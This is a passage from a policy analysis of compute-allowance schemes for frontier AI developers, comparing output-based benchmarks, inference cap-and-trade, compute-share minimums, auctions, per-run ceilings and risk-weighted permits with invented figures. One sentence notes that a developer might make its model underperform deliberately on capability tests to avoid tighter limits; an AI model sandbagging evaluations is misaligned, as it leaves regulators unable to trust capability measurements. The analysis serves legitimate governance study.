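| | Share of tokens served | Share of revenue | Allowances by tokens | Allowances by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 30% | 60% | 9 | 18 |
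| Developer B | 60% | 30% | 18 | 9 |
| Developer C | 10% | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Developer D | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If output is measured in tokens, A cannot repeat its last training run, while B can train with four and a half times as much compute as before. If output is measured in revenue, A's allowance is twice B's. Each developer's training efficiency is the same in both cases.

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers already count tokens because they charge for them, so an auditor could check the total against bills and server logs. But tokens are far less uniform than tonnes of clinker, because the compute needed for each one depends on the size of the model. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that a model with half a trillion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to handle a query and response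 totalling 750 tokens, or roughly 10¹² FLOP per token. By the same arithmetic, a model with 5 billion parameters needs a hundredth as much.

The difference would make token counts easy to inflate. Suppose the benchmark gives a developer permission for 10¹² FLOP of training for every token it serves, and permission is worth 0.3c per FLOP, where c is the cost of a FLOP, as in the earlier padding example. A useless token from the large model would cost more than the permission it earns, but one from the small model would cost only a thirtieth of what it earns. The developer could offer the small model for free, make its answers longer, or pay another company to send it queries around the clock.

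Fischer describes something similar in the phase-out of leaded petrol in the United States. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency set an average lead content for leaded petrol, and refineries that used less lead could sell credits to those that used more. Since only leaded petrol earned credits, it became profitable to add a little lead to unleaded petrol. New small businesses also diluted leaded petrol with alcohol to generate credits. By the end of 1985 about 600 of these blenders were taking part in a programme designed for fewer than 200 refineries.

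Revenue is harder to fake, because somebody has to pay and auditors already check companies' accounts. Two companies can still buy similar amounts of service from each other and both report higher sales. A company that includes its model in an office suite or a search engine has to decide how much of the price is for AI, and an allowance tied to revenue would give it a reason to choose a high figure. Revenue also depends on prices, so if competition halves the price of a million tokens, the industry's revenue may fall while its customers use more tokens than before.

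A developer that plans to sell only after it has built a very capable model gets no allowance under either measure. Both measures also undercount the output of developers that publish their models' weights, the files needed to run them, because other companies then serve most of the tokens and collect most of the revenue. If the regulator credits the companies that serve these models, those companies receive training allowances even though they may never train a model. They could sell the allowances if the scheme allowed trading.

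Capability per FLOP seems closer to what the EU rewards, since it compares a result with the resources used to achieve it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests monitoring a slowdown with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Dividing such a score by training compute would strongly favour small models. If A, B and C score 150, 145 and 140, they have 15, 36 and 140 points per unit of compute, so C would receive about 22 of the 30 units and A fewer than 2.5. C may also owe its score to distillation from A's model, which takes little compute.

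The index also has no natural zero. If two models used the same compute and scored 10 and 20, the better one would earn twice as many allowances. Adding 100 to every score would reduce its advantage to 9 per cent. Developers could also train their models for the tests, though keeping the questions private would make this harder. The AI Futures Project worries about the opposite problem in its own proposals, where a high score could bring tighter limits and a company might therefore make its model underperform deliberately. A developer without customers could earn allowances from benchmark scores as soon as it had a model to test, but D has no model. The scheme is meant to slow the growth of capability, yet it would allow a developer more compute as it became better at turning compute into capability.

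Published safety work is the only one of the four that D could produce before training a model of its own. Subsidizing it would also lead to more of it, which a regulator presumably wants. But a count of papers would encourage developers to split one result into five papers, and a panel that judged their quality would be deciding how much each company could train. Developers would also present work on capabilities as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find that distinction very difficult, because most research will probably mix the two.

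### A cap-and-trade scheme for inference

Bornstein and Bedi propose allowances for AI deployment. Their aims are to reduce energy use and to help academics and smaller companies compete, so their scheme is not a plan for slowing frontier training. They set out two formulas for free allocation from existing emissions markets:

grandfathering: allowances = γ × historical use

benchmarking: allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

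The scaling factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so allowances shrink relative to the historical level. A firm-specific growth cap has the same form with a multiplier above 1. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish past violations or monopolistic conduct. The regulator can therefore use it to directly favour one company over another.

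They choose benchmarking and restrict it to inference for consumers, because they think a cap on all the FLOP used in AI development would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. They estimate that OpenAI alone uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year on inference, which also brings in much of the companies' revenue. Companies above a set level of compute would receive allowances in units of electrical power, which they could trade or save for later years. Giving every company the same number of allowances would force a large one to turn users away, so the number depends on output, measured as the FLOP a company uses. The benchmark is an amount of power per FLOP.

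The paper includes a theorem that companies use fewer FLOP under cap-and-trade. In the model behind it, a company that uses x FLOP suffers a performance loss of 1/xᵏ, which falls as x grows, and pays a for each FLOP. Without a scheme it chooses

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

With a scheme, the company may use F FLOP under its free allowances and can buy or sell permission at a price p per FLOP. It then chooses

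x = (k / (a + p))^(1/(k+1))

Every FLOP now has an extra cost of p, because the company either buys permission for it or gives up the chance to sell that permission. With the invented values k = 1 and a = p = 0.01, use falls from 10 to about 7.1. The result doesn't depend on F, so a larger free allocation makes the company richer but doesn't change how much it computes.

That holds only if F is fixed, and the theorem treats it as fixed. Under Bornstein and Bedi's allocation rule, F depends on the FLOP the company uses. Write r for the benchmark power per FLOP divided by the company's own power per FLOP, with an assistance factor of 1. The company's allowances then cover F = r × x, and putting this into their model gives

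x = (k / (a + p × (1 − r)))^(1/(k+1))

This extension is not part of their paper. With the same invented values, it gives:

| Allocation | FLOP used |
|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 |
| Fixed in advance | 7.1 |
| By own FLOP, company less efficient than the benchmark (r = 0.8) | 9.1 |
| By own FLOP, company at the benchmark (r = 1) | 10 |
| By own FLOP, company more efficient than the benchmark (r = 1.2) | 11.2 |

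A company at the benchmark uses as much compute as it would without the scheme, because each FLOP earns enough allowances to cover it. A more efficient company uses more compute than it would without the scheme, because each FLOP also earns a small surplus to sell. A delay between use and allocation restores part of the scheme's effect. If the allowances arrive a year later and the company discounts them by 10 per cent, a company at the benchmark uses about 9.5.

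The scheme would still encourage companies to save energy. A company that halves its power per FLOP needs half as many allowances but receives as many as before. The scheme is output-based allocation when measured by energy, but when measured by computation it allocates by the quantity that will fall according to the theorem. Böhringer and Lange's warning about emission-based allocation then applies, because the effective price of a FLOP drops from p to p × (1 − r). Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten every year and so reduce the total number of FLOP. But if companies' efficiency improves as fast as the benchmark tightens, r and the incentive stay the same.

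The formula alone does not limit the total, because allowances increase with use. A separate limit would solve this, as the cap and the correction factor do in the EU. For frontier training, a benchmark in power per FLOP would encourage developers to buy more efficient chips but do little to limit the size of their runs.

### Fourteen units of inference for one of capabilities work

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposes a rule that more closely resembles an output-based limit on research. A frontier company would have to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving models to outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research with published results. That leaves at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable, including training and experiments. These figures are examples, and the group describes its proposals as tentative.

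The AI Futures Project presents these as minimum shares of compute, but they can also be read as an allowance formula. That reading is an interpretation, and it follows from the arithmetic. For every 20 units of compute at the minimums, 14 go to inference, 5 to safety and 1 to capabilities work. So

permitted capabilities compute = 1/14 × external inference compute

as long as the company also does 5 units of safety research for each unit of capabilities work. External inference is the output and 1/14 is the benchmark. The company's past training runs don't enter the formula, so their baseline weight is zero.

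Like other output-based allocations, this one subsidizes output. Suppose a unit of compute costs c, safety research earns the company nothing, and a unit of capabilities work is worth V to it. Expanding by 20 units costs 20c and brings in V plus whatever the 14 units of inference earn. If V is 6c, the company breaks even when inference earns c per unit, which is its cost. If V is 9c, it breaks even at about 0.79c per unit, so it can sell inference at 21 per cent below cost. A limit of 5 per cent could well make the last unit of capabilities work that valuable. Customers would get cheap AI, and developers would have a reason to build more data centres.

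As in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, the formula measures output by the amount of compute used. It ignores tokens, so generating many answers with a tiny model would add little to a developer's allowance. But wasteful inference would count in full, so a developer that learned to serve the same customers with half the compute would lose half its capabilities allowance, unless lower prices brought in enough new demand.

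A company could game the proposal by having an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buying the data back, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or anything else retained from external inference. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that the inference was external. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice.

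The main safeguard for the safety share is publication. By default, companies would publish the results and code from all work done with that compute, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was made public. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would therefore bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Companies could also donate their safety share to outside safety organizations.

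Companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments if publication would reveal them. The AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum at around 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise it as the rules improved. Even at 25 per cent, the project assumes in its modelling that safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. On that assumption, 14 units of inference come with the equivalent of two units of capabilities work.

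The conditions cover data that flows back to the developer more fully than they cover who the customer is. A friendly start-up could buy inference at a low price, use it for AI research and later sell the findings to the developer. The ban on buying AI-generated data might cover the experimental results, but it is less clear whether it would cover buying an idea or hiring the person who had it. An auditor would have to check that customers exist and also examine what they do with the model.

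Developer D has no customers, so it could do no capabilities work. To train a first model with one unit of compute, it would have to serve 14 units of inference with somebody else's model and do 5 units of safety research. The proposal applies to frontier companies, so D might be exempt at first, but a cut-off gives companies an incentive to stay below it. Sweden taxed nitrogen oxide emissions from large boilers and returned the revenue in proportion to the energy they produced. Fischer notes that several plants kept boilers at 48 or 49 gigawatt-hours, just below the 50 at which the tax applied.

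The AI Futures Project itself sees constant shares as a second-best way to slow development. Constant shares provide most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, but the group would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. It would prefer limits based on assessed risk, if governments and auditors could apply them competently.

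### Where the comparison with steel fails

A steel plant emits carbon dioxide with each tonne it makes, so emissions per tonne measure how cleanly it produces steel. But an AI developer trains a model before selling it, and the compute used for training doesn't grow with sales. If two developers each train a model with 10 units of compute, and one serves ten times as many customers, it will have used a tenth as much training compute per customer, even if the models and training methods are identical. A benchmark based on the best performers would then measure commercial success. With only five developers, the best tenth would also be less than one company, so in practice a single company would set the standard for all.

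Inference is closer to steel, because every answer takes computation. A regulator could set a benchmark for compute per answer if it could define comparable answers, but that would be difficult because one request may need a sentence and another several hours of work by an AI agent. The definition of the product would matter at least as much as it does for white and grey cement clinker. Fischer notes that high emitters prefer their own narrow category with a generous standard, while low emitters prefer to share a category with high emitters. A developer of slow, expensive reasoning models would surely ask for a separate benchmark.

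The EU has also lacked a countable product in some cases, so it uses fallback benchmarks for heat and fuel. An allowance based on inference compute would be a similar fallback, because it counts an input to the service rather than the service itself.

Two other parts of the EU's solution don't require a product that can be counted. A regulator can set the total separately from the formula that divides it, and it can use base years that ended before anyone knew the rule. If it used output from those years, developers could not gain allowances by serving more tokens now, so the subsidy would disappear. But the allocation would favour whoever had the most customers then, and it would go out of date as quickly as an early compute baseline. Updating the figures would keep the allocation current but would subsidize whatever the regulator counts. The AI Futures Project's minimums are meant to use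 this effect to move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work.

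## Auctioned and tradable compute allowances

In an auction, a developer gets as many allowances as it is willing to pay for, regardless of its past sales or training. The regulator fixes the total number of allowances, and each developer states how many it would buy at various prices. The regulator then picks the price at which demand equals the total. In the simplest version, every winner pays that price.

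Suppose that each unit of training compute in the invented industry requires one allowance and that each developer trains one model a year. The largest runs of A, B, C and D used 10, 4, 1 and 0 units, a total of 15, so a growth factor of 2 gives 30 allowances for the first year. A would not have earned any allowances for itself by padding its last run, and D can buy allowances on the first day despite having no history.

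The total still needs a starting figure. If it is based on the industry's recent use, a large buyer can gain by using extra compute to inflate it. One extra FLOP from A raises the total by g FLOP, which lowers the price of all the allowances A buys. If a 1 per cent larger supply lowers the price by 1 per cent, A saves its share of all purchases times what the extra FLOP would have been worth to it under a firm-specific cap. In the earlier example with invented prices, that worth was about 2.2c for a FLOP costing c. A developer that buys 16 of the 30 allowances would therefore save about 1.2c and profit even if the extra compute were useless, while one that buys 9 would save only 0.66c. As with a shared cap, writing the totals into the rule in advance removes this incentive.

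Past use also becomes valuable again if bidders expect a later switch to free allocation based on it. In the same example, a useless FLOP under auctioning costs c to compute and uses up an allowance worth 0.3c, for a total of 1.3c. If the switch would bring the developer permission worth 2.2c, padding is profitable when the developer thinks the switch is at least 59 per cent likely. Even at lower odds, bidders would pay somewhat more for allowances to build up a record of use. Such a switch is plausible, since European industry has fought hard to keep its free allowances.

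### Who ends up using the allowances

If firms can trade allowances, who receives them need not determine who uses them. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs*, proved that in a competitive permit market, the initial allocation of permits does not affect who ends up using them. A firm that uses a free permit gives up what it could have earned by selling it, so using a free permit costs as much as buying one.

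Suppose allowances trade at $1 billion each, and at that price A wants to use 16, B 9, C 3 and D 2. The table compares an auction, free allocation in proportion to past runs (20, 8, 2 and 0), and free allocation in equal shares of 7.5.

| | Final use | Free, by past runs | Free, equal shares | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 16 | receives $4bn | pays $8.5bn | pays $16bn |
| Developer B | 9 | pays $1bn | pays $1.5bn | pays $9bn |
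| Developer C | 3 | pays $1bn | receives $4.5bn | pays $3bn |
| Developer D | 2 | pays $2bn | receives $5.5bn | pays $2bn |

D trains with 2 units in every case. Under a firm-specific cap without trading it could train nothing, so D can enter because it can buy allowances, which doesn't require an auction. The auction affects who gets the money. A is $20 billion better off if it receives its allowances free, which it could spend on chips, researchers or lower prices.

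The result holds only if no firm is large enough to influence the price. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, examined a market in which one large firm can influence the price and the others take it as given. The large firm's final use depends on how many permits it starts with. If it starts with more than it needs, it keeps the price up by selling too few, and if it starts with fewer, it keeps the price down by buying too few. The market reaches the competitive outcome only if the large firm starts with exactly the number it would use in that outcome.

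A can play the large firm here. Assume that the other three together use one allowance less for every $100 million increase in the price, and that each allowance A uses is worth $100 million less to it than the one before. Working through Hahn's logic with these invented figures gives:

| Allowances A starts with | A's final use | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (free, by past runs) | 17.3 | $1.13bn |
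| 16 | 16 | $1bn |
| 0 (auction) | 10.7 | $0.47bn |

The auction departs furthest from the competitive outcome because A has to buy everything it uses. A holds back its bids, so the price falls by more than half and the government collects $14 billion instead of $30 billion. The developers still use 30 units in total, so the cap holds. A regulator mainly worried about the leader might welcome the result, since A trains with a third less compute. But A might instead bid more than its own training justifies to keep rivals out, which Hahn's model doesn't include.

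Hahn and Stavins (2011), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, reviewed whether the outcome of trading is independent of the initial allocation in practice. Besides market power, they list transaction costs, firms that don't minimise their costs, and allocations that depend on firms' later behaviour as reasons it might not be. They found support for independence in some trading systems but not all. Their cases included the US acid rain programme and the EU's carbon market, which have hundreds or thousands of participants. An auction for frontier training might have five serious bidders, which would make it much more exposed to the market power problem Hahn described.

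### Compute and robot permits in AI 2040

The most detailed scenario with auctioned compute permits is "Plan A" in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay its development until 2040. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan.

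The participating countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, which inspectors monitor, and let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. Each government auctions permits to build robots or compute, and buyers can trade them freely. Rodriguez and Cox mention a limit of one doubling a year instead, but they are describing economic growth there, so that limit may apply to the economy and not to hardware.

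Fourfold growth is well above Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold growth in recent chip sales, so the same limit would not restrain the industry today. It does restrain the industry in the scenario, because demand for hardware in an economy full of AI workers far exceeds the cap. By 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

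Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes the plan as having the government pay the "majority" of the permit fees to all American adults, starting at $45,000 each in 2032. For roughly 270 million adults, that comes to about $12 trillion. Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, so the figures are at least compatible if the government sells that many in one year. But they depend on an economy that doesn't exist yet and are of little use for estimating what compute permits would sell for now.

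*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats these permits as a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income. Companies must pay before they build, which makes the charge harder to evade than a tax on hardware they already own. But the permits redistribute only income, and a small group still owns the hardware. A citizen's dividend would therefore do little for a company that wants to compete with those owners.

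*AI 2040* also helps such companies by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. That would improve the permit market too, since a single buyer has less influence on the price when there are dozens of others. An auction among today's few frontier developers would lack this advantage.

The permits are mainly for specialised hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A primarily regulates AI chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, and not the ones in phones and laptops. A company could in principle combine hundreds of small chips to match one H100, but communication delays and memory shortages make each small chip much less useful than its raw speed suggests. A high permit price would still make the attempt more tempting.

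Even if each country auctions its own permits, the countries would still have to agree on how many each may sell. Allocating permits by population would favour China over the United States. Allocating them by existing hardware would bring back grandfathering, for governments instead of companies, and give both countries a reason to build as much as possible before the deal.

Some supporters of the plan would set a much tighter limit. One, commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, preferred to let research on better methods continue but slow it by heavily restricting the supply of compute. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Such a limit would make permits scarcer and give the leading companies more reason to corner them.

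### Why trading needs a per-run ceiling

Tradable allowances limit the industry's total compute, but one buyer can pool them in a single run. In the invented industry, the growth factor of 2 was meant to let A go from 10 units to 20 in the first year. If A buys all 30 allowances, it can train a model with three times the compute of its last one. A buyer could exceed the intended growth by far more if the allowances covered all research compute, which they would have to do to slow research done through many small experiments. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, as in felipecalerof's estimate, the industry's total would be about ten times as large, and one buyer could put all of it into a single run.

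| Largest possible run | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, allowances for final runs only | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| No ceiling, allowances for all research compute | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Ceiling that doubles yearly from A's record of 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The second row is an extreme case, since no developer would put all its research compute into one run, let alone buy everyone else's. But even without trading, if A held two-thirds of the 300 allowances, it could multiply its record by five using a quarter of them and keep the rest for experiments. Several companies could also pool their allowances for a joint model.

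felipecalerof wants a cap on individual training runs for this reason, as a backstop to a company-wide limit on research compute. The backstop also helps against cheating, because a company can relabel thousands of small experiments as customer service more easily than it can disguise one enormous training run.

Permits for hardware, as in *AI 2040*, leave even more room for pooling, because a chip's owner can use it year after year. A company with one-thousandth of the 5 billion H100-equivalents in the US cap for 2032 could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by running its chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. That is around 35 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The plan therefore relies on separate rules for how quickly AI capabilities may grow.

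With a ceiling of 20 units and a total of 30, A can double its largest run and at least 10 allowances remain for other models. But the ceiling needs its own baseline, and one that tracked the largest run to date would again reward A for padding. If the path is fixed in advance, the regulator has to choose starting figures for both the total and the ceiling, and the auction only divides the total among developers.

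### Permits weighted by risk

Carbon trading works partly because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. felipecalerof objects that compute is different because a FLOP used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one used in a start-up. If C sells its 3 allowances to A, the total stays at 30, but A's run grows from 16 units to 19 and the industry's most capable model probably becomes more capable. The highest bidders may also be the riskiest, because a company that expects AI to speed up its own research has an especially strong reason to buy compute. That feedback loop between AI and AI research is one of the dangers a slowdown is supposed to address.

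A per-run ceiling answers part of the objection, since no sale can then push a run above the ceiling. Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes another answer in an article for the World Economic Forum. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and cap the total compute for those runs over a given period. Developers would need tradable permits, and independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier. As a formula, the proposal amounts to

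permits needed = risk multiplier × training compute

Christoph gives no values for the multiplier. If it were, for example, 0.8 for a developer with strong safeguards and 1.5 for one with weak safeguards, the first would need 16 permits for a 20-unit run and the second would need 30. If permits cost $1 billion each, better safeguards would save the developer $14 billion, which is a far stronger incentive than a good reputation.

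With so much at stake, developers would put great pressure on the evaluators, as European companies did on the Commission over its benchmarks. The multiplier also loosens the limit on physical compute. If every developer qualifies for 0.8, the 30 permits cover 37.5 units of training, 25% more than the nominal cap. The regulator could issue fewer permits to compensate, but then each developer would gain less from improving its safeguards if the others improved theirs too. Either way, a per-run ceiling should count actual FLOP, so that a favourable evaluation doesn't allow a larger run.

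Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs to know how many permits to buy before it trains a model, but evaluators can't test the model until it exists. They could assess the company's security and its previous model, then correct the multiplier after training. But a developer whose new model turned out more dangerous than expected would then have to buy more permits, perhaps when none were left for sale, and would have a reason to hide the danger.

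Christoph would enforce the scheme through random audits and escalating penalties that make compliance cheaper than evasion. He notes that cloud companies already track use by the GPU-hour. He would spend auction revenue on auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them, which would give more countries a stake in the scheme. The dividend in *AI 2040*, by contrast, goes to a country's own citizens.

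Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers could split workloads to stay below the threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring for surveillance. He compares his multiplier to the risk weights in banks' capital requirements, which raise similar problems, and argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. This is a reasonable argument for choosing permits over voluntary commitments, but a less convincing one for choosing them over a simple per-run ceiling, which needs no price.

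### Outbidding and hoarding

An auction favours developers with money. A can pay for allowances out of its revenue, but D has to pay before it has a product, so it must convince a bank or investor to fund it even if its research team is better than A's. D is still better off than under a firm-specific cap of zero, and both developers pay the same price per allowance. If A outbids D because it can put the compute to better use, the auction is working as intended.

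The more serious concern is that A will outbid D to avoid competition. Misiolek and Elder (1989) showed in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights* that a dominant firm may buy more permits than it needs to raise its rivals' costs. Suppose A would earn $50 billion a year if it had the only model of its kind. If B trained a comparable one, A would earn $30 billion and B $10 billion, before paying for allowances. A would then pay up to $20 billion to keep B out, while B could pay no more than $10 billion to get in, so A would win the allowances even if it never used them.

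Hoarding becomes more expensive as the number of potential rivals grows. A has to buy enough allowances to stop all of them, and its purchases raise the price. Anyone who sells to a rival can also undo the effort. With only two or three companies close behind, A might think it worth the cost.

Someone who wants AI to slow down would not see unused allowances as a loss, because they mean less training. Environmental groups have bought US sulphur dioxide allowances to keep anyone from using them, and an AI safety charity could do the same. But a company that can save its allowances may use them all later. If A saved 10 allowances in the first year and 20 in the second, it could add 30 units of training to the third year's total of 120.

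Trading can also prevent a safety pause from reducing total training. If A stops training halfway through the year and sells its remaining allowances, B and C can use them, and the industry trains as much as before. If A keeps them, total training falls, but A loses the money it paid for them. A regulator could buy back allowances from a developer that pauses and cancel them. The regulator would have to cap its offer at the original price, or developers would buy allowances just to resell them.

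Prices from such a small market may also mislead the regulator. In the example based on Hahn's model, the price fell to $0.47 billion although the cap was as tight as before. A regulator might read this as weak demand, conclude that the cap was barely limiting compute, and tighten it. It might also attribute a high price to the cap when hoarding was the cause. A minimum price protects the revenue, but it doesn't show what allowances would cost in a competitive market.

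Bidders also risk winning too few allowances. If D needs 2 units to train a useful first model, 1 unit may be worth almost nothing to it. In a combinatorial auction, developers can make all-or-nothing bids for a package of allowances. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes such auctions for computing time itself, where one customer may need an uninterrupted stretch and another may accept breaks. The same method would suit training allowances, though it makes it harder to see why one bidder lost to another.

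### Purchase limits, set-asides and expiry dates

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market run by states in the north-eastern US, limits each bidder and its affiliates together to 25 per cent of the allowances in a single auction. With only four bidders, that rule would defeat the purpose of the auction. Each could buy at most 7.5 of the 30 allowances, so the regulator could sell them all only if every developer bought its maximum, and A couldn't repeat its 10-unit run. A limit of two-thirds would match the 20-unit ceiling and leave 10 allowances for the others, but it would still allow A to hoard several units it didn't need.

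Even with a purchase limit at the auction, A could buy more allowances from other developers afterward. California's carbon market therefore also has a holding limit, which limits how many allowances a company may have in its accounts. For compute, the holding limit should also count the allowances a developer has already used that year, so that A can't use up its first 20 and then buy more.

A set-aside reserves part of the total for smaller bidders. If the regulator reserved 5 of the 30 allowances for developers whose largest run is below 2 units, C and D wouldn't have to bid against A for them. The price in this separate auction would probably be lower, so C could profit by buying there and reselling to A. A ban on resale to larger developers would prevent that, but would also leave C with worthless allowances if its plans changed.

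In 1996, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set aside a block of mobile phone spectrum licences for companies below a certain size and let the winners pay in instalments. One winner, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licences and paid a tenth up front. It filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law had barred the cancellation. Much of the spectrum went unused for years in the meantime.

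The instalments probably did more damage than the set-aside. A company that pays a tenth up front can bid high, keep the licence if its value rises and default if it falls. A regulator selling compute allowances could demand full payment before a run begins, though this would exclude some of the small developers a set-aside is meant to help. One-year allowances would limit how long a bankrupt owner could tie them up.

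Expiry dates are also the most direct way to prevent stockpiling, because A can't use its first-year allowances in the third year if they have lapsed. But developers may rush to use their allowances in December, before they expire. Once A has paid for an allowance, a last stretch of training only needs to be worth the cost of the chips. A developer that discovers a safety problem in November would have to choose between training anyway and losing its allowances, unless it could sell them in time. The regulator could let developers carry over a small share, such as a tenth, or extend the expiry date for a run that had already begun. In both cases, the per-run ceiling should stay at the level for the year in which the allowances were issued, so that developers can't get a larger run by waiting.

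## Rules for new entrants, mergers and split companies

Developer D can bid in an auction, but under a firm-specific cap its limit stays at zero because it has no past run to multiply. Mergers and splits also raise problems, since a merged company has two histories and a spin-off may have none. No regulator has had to settle these cases for compute, so the rules below are derived from the cap formula. The examples again use the invented industry, with largest runs of 10, 4, 1 and 0 units and a growth factor of 2.

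### Floors, reserves and borrowed baselines

A floor is a run size below which no cap applies. felipecalerof includes a similar threshold in the proposed tax on research compute, which would start only above a certain amount to spare small actors. Two state laws that impose transparency duties on AI developers, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If a growth cap used that figure as its floor, an entrant could train a model with a fifth of Grok 4's training compute without being capped. On the invented scale, where A's record is 10, that floor would be 2 units.

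D can then train with 2 units in year 1. If the floor never moves, D will still be at 2 in year 3, when A's cap is 80. The regulator can double the floor each year or use D's first run as its baseline. Either way, D can have 2, 4 and then 8 units, the same as C and a tenth of A's cap. The first run needs a limit too, because if D could set its baseline with a run of any size, it would be the only developer without a cap and would have a strong incentive to make that run very large.

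A reserve, like the one the EU keeps for new plants, needs a total to draw on, so it suits a compute budget or tradable allowances better than a ceiling on single runs. Suppose the regulator treats the first-year limits as 30 allowances and holds back a tenth. A's share falls from 20 to 18, B's from 8 to 7.2 and C's from 2 to 1.8, and D can claim 3. Unlike with a floor, the total stays the same, because D's allowances come out of the existing developers' shares. D's share also depends on who else applies. If five entrants divide the reserve equally, each gets 0.6 allowances, which may be too little to train anything useful.

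The regulator could instead let D borrow an existing developer's baseline, as if D had already matched that developer's largest run. With B's baseline of 4, D could train with 8 units in the first year, while C, which has already trained a model, could use only 2. C's owners would then benefit from closing the company and founding a new one. To prevent that, the regulator would have to offer the borrowed baseline to every developer with a smaller baseline, which amounts to a floor of 8 units that doubles each year. Borrowing from C avoids the problem but gives D no more than the floor of 2.

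These are D's limits under each remedy, including gradual convergence, which moves every developer from its own cap to a shared one:

| Remedy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 2 units that doubles each year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Reserve of a tenth, with D as the only claimant | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Baseline borrowed from B | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Convergence over three years | 6.7 | 26.7 | 80 |

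### Gradual convergence

Under convergence, each developer's cap is a weighted average of its firm-specific cap and the shared cap:

capᵢ = (1 − aₜ) × own path + aₜ × shared path

The weight aₜ rises from 0 to 1. Suppose it is 1/3 in year 1, 2/3 in year 2 and 1 in year 3, and the rule sets a shared path of 20, 40 and 80 units. B's cap in year 1 is then two-thirds of 8 plus one-third of 20, or 12.

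| | Own path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20, 40, 80 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Developer B | 8, 16, 32 | 12 | 32 | 80 |
| Developer C | 2, 4, 8 | 8 | 28 | 80 |
| Developer D | 0, 0, 0 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 80 |

D gains the most, and C's cap in year 3 is ten times what it would have been on C's own path. A's cap doesn't change, but A loses its protected lead over B, which shrinks from 2.5 times at the start to 25% in year 2 and disappears in year 3. A still gets two years in which no follower may match its largest run, which it wouldn't get under a shared cap from the first day.

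Like the fixed shared path, convergence on the leader's path raises the industry's total for year 3 from 120 units to 320. To keep the total at 120, the regulator would have to start the shared path from the average of all four baselines, including D's zero. That path would be 7.5, 15 and 30 units. A's caps would then be 15.8, 23.3 and 30 units, so A could triple its largest run in three years instead of multiplying it by eight.

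The reward for padding a baseline shrinks because the developer's own record counts for less each year. In the earlier padding example, a useless FLOP earned about 2.2 times its cost, c, over five years. With three-year convergence, it earns 0.36c in the first year instead of 0.54c, 0.16c in the second instead of 0.49c, and nothing in the last three. The total is about 0.52c, so useless padding loses money. Extra training is still profitable if it recovers more than about 48 per cent of its cost by improving the model.

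Slower convergence reduces the reward for padding much less. If the weight rises by a tenth each year, padding is worth about 1.6c over the same five years. If developers expect politicians to stop the process at one-third, it is worth about 1.5c. The calculation assumes that nobody can still influence the shared path. If the regulator takes its starting figure from A's measured run, A's padding raises both parts of the formula and remains worth 2.2c, before subtracting any harm to A from its rivals' higher limits.

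### Splitting a company to multiply its allowance

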